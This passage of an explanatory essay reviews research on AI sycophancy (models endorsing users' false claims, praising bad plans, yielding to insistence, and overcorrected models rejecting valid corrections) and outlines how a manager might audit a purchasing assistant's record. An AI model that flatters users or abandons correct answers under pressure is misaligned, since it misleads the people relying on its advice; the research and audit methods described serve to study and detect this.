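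The researchers then showed 200 participants pairs of replies to other people's accounts of their quarrels. Both replies in each pair said the writer was in the wrong, but one was more receptive. Participants rated the receptive version 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale when the original came from a person, and 0.13 points higher when it came from an AI system. They also thought the writer would be more likely to listen to it. The same general pattern held among participants who thought the writer was in the wrong, so sympathy for the writer doesn't explain it.

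The study measured what onlookers expected and didn't test whether the writers would have listened. Still, it gives the manager good reason not to treat warmth as evidence against goodwill. Someone who wants a buyer to abandon a bad plan has reason to say so gently.

Warmth and independence can conflict if a developer handles them badly. Isley and colleagues found that simply instructing models to be more receptive could also make them more deferential. When the researchers first anchored a model to its independent judgment, it became much more receptive without giving way.

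### Agreement and praise inside a model

Outside judges see only the text, and those who don't know the right answer can't tell a false agreement from a true one. Researchers who can inspect a model's internal workings have another way to distinguish them.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, gave models simple arithmetic and factual questions along with a user's claim about the answer, such as that 18 − 12 is 5. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion, so if it then endorsed a wrong claim, ignorance couldn't be the reason.

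A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers. For each behavior, the researchers averaged these numbers over examples that showed the behavior and subtracted the average over examples that didn't. If the resulting direction captures the behavior, adding a multiple of it to the model's numbers as the model writes should produce more of that behavior.

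The researchers compared the directions for genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and praise using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity between the two kinds of agreement was about 0.99 in the early layers but fell to 0.07 by the 25th. Praise was nearly unrelated to both throughout. The model therefore seems to represent agreement in its early layers, and whether the claim is true only in later ones.

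Changing one behavior had little effect on the others. In the model Qwen3-30B, adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of such agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points, while the largest change in either of the other behaviors averaged 1 point. The side effects were larger in a smaller Llama model, where adding the direction for praise changed the rate of praise by 38.8 points and that of another behavior by 7.9.

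These results make compliments a poor guide to false agreement. An assistant may praise everyone and still be accurate, or endorse every mistake in a dry tone. But results on sums may not apply to decisions such as choosing suppliers, and the researchers had no realistic benchmark for praise.

The manager probably can't inspect her vendor's model, but she can still check whether the assistant praised the buyer's plan out of ignorance. She can give it the toner figures in a new conversation, without hinting at what anyone wants. If it says that six years' supply is too much, it probably could have seen the problem when it praised the plan.

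### When moving toward the user is reasonable

A critic could object that many of these tests treat users' opinions as worthless. A buyer who has dealt with a supplier for ten years knows things about it that the assistant doesn't, so an assistant that ignored her opinion would advise her badly. *Pander Score* excludes prompts that offer new evidence, but a real purchasing record is full of them.

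Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that factual sycophancy is mostly a fault in the useful process of revising answers in light of new information. They added a false claim to factual questions and varied who made it. Four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, adopted the claim more often when it came from an apparently reliable source than from the user. The more accurate the prompt said the source had been, the more often the models followed it. When the user and a trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

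The researchers also looked for a shared mechanism in two small open models. In each, they took 1,000 of the model's billions of weights that supported agreement with users' mistakes and set them to zero. Both models became less sycophantic and kept most of their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

This evidence is a good reason not to count every change of mind against the assistant, but it doesn't rule out approval as part of the explanation. The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. Training on approval could explain why they give a user's bare assertion too much weight. The researchers also found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism produces excessive praise or social sycophancy.

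When the manager reads the record, she can check whether the assistant changed its recommendation after learning a new fact. If a buyer reports that Supplier A has offered free delivery and the assistant then recommends Supplier A, it has responded to a fact. If the buyer only repeats that she really likes Supplier A, the assistant has no new reason to change its recommendation.

### Systems that learn to resist everything

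Developers who penalize agreement can end up with a system that resists good evidence as well as bad. When Cheng, Yu and colleagues instructed models to be less validating, the models stopped affirming users even where affirmation was appropriate. Adding "when it is appropriate to do so" to the instruction didn't help much, because the models tended to apply it either to nearly every message or to almost none.

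*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often four small open models dropped a correct answer because the user insisted on another one, and how often they corrected a wrong answer after receiving a note with relevant evidence. Training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking task lowered the first rate by 32.9 percentage points, but also lowered the second by about 50.

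Training for both goals at once worked better, but it failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and task.

Ma and colleagues also found that before any of this training, all four models made fewer corrections when the evidence came as the user's own claim, by 7 to 15 points on average. A model can therefore give in too easily when a user insists and still put too little weight on the evidence she offers.

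An older experiment showed a similar overcorrection. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), a user gave models the correct answer to questions they had answered wrongly, but said she wasn't sure. After fine-tuning against sycophancy, the models accepted only 27.4 to 46.7 percent of these corrections.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found a related pattern in more capable models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. When a trustworthy source made the same suggestion, the rates were 27 and 98 percent. Opus 5 would look far better than Sonnet 5 on a test of sycophancy alone, but it was only slightly more likely to adopt a suggestion from a trustworthy source than from a user.

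The trade-off may be avoidable. Models trained with the 2025 paper's own method resisted sycophancy while accepting between 64.8 and 79.6 percent of valid corrections. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that giving in and self-correction look like a single tendency when a model can't finish its reasoning. When the model has enough room to reason, the two can be told apart, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. A developer can therefore aim for a system that resists pressure and accepts valid corrections, and an evaluator should measure both.

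### What to look for in the six-month record

The manager could start with the orders before turning to the conversations. She can use invoices, stock levels and price lists to list the requests that were mistaken when staff made them. There may be only a dozen among hundreds of routine orders. For each one, she should record whether the assistant spoke up, what information it had, and whether it backed down because of new facts or only because staff insisted. She should also note who made the request, in case the assistant was more candid with junior staff.

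She also needs to check some requests that looked odd but were sound. If the assistant objected to those just as often, its objections to the bad requests are weak evidence of goodwill.

Next, she could ask staff to rate the advice from the first three months again, now that they know how the orders turned out. A colleague from another department could read the disputed requests and, before seeing the assistant's answers, write down what a good adviser should have said. This stops the assistant's friendly tone from influencing the colleague's standard.

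If the record contains too few episodes that separate goodwill from approval-seeking, she can create more. She might take 20 old comparisons of bids and write two versions of each that differ only in which supplier the buyer prefers. She should run them in new conversations with the assistant's memory switched off, and run one version twice to see how much the answers vary by chance. If the recommendation changes in 2 of the 20 cases when she repeats a version, but in 11 when she switches the buyer's preference, the assistant is probably following that preference in many of those 11.

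She should run this test on the product her department uses rather than rely on a published score for the underlying model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found differences between a chat interface and the programming interface developers use.

Someone judging the record can ignore the compliments. When the assistant drafted the order for six years' worth of toner, a note giving the office's yearly usage would have been evidence of goodwill, even if it had begun by praising the buyer's planning.
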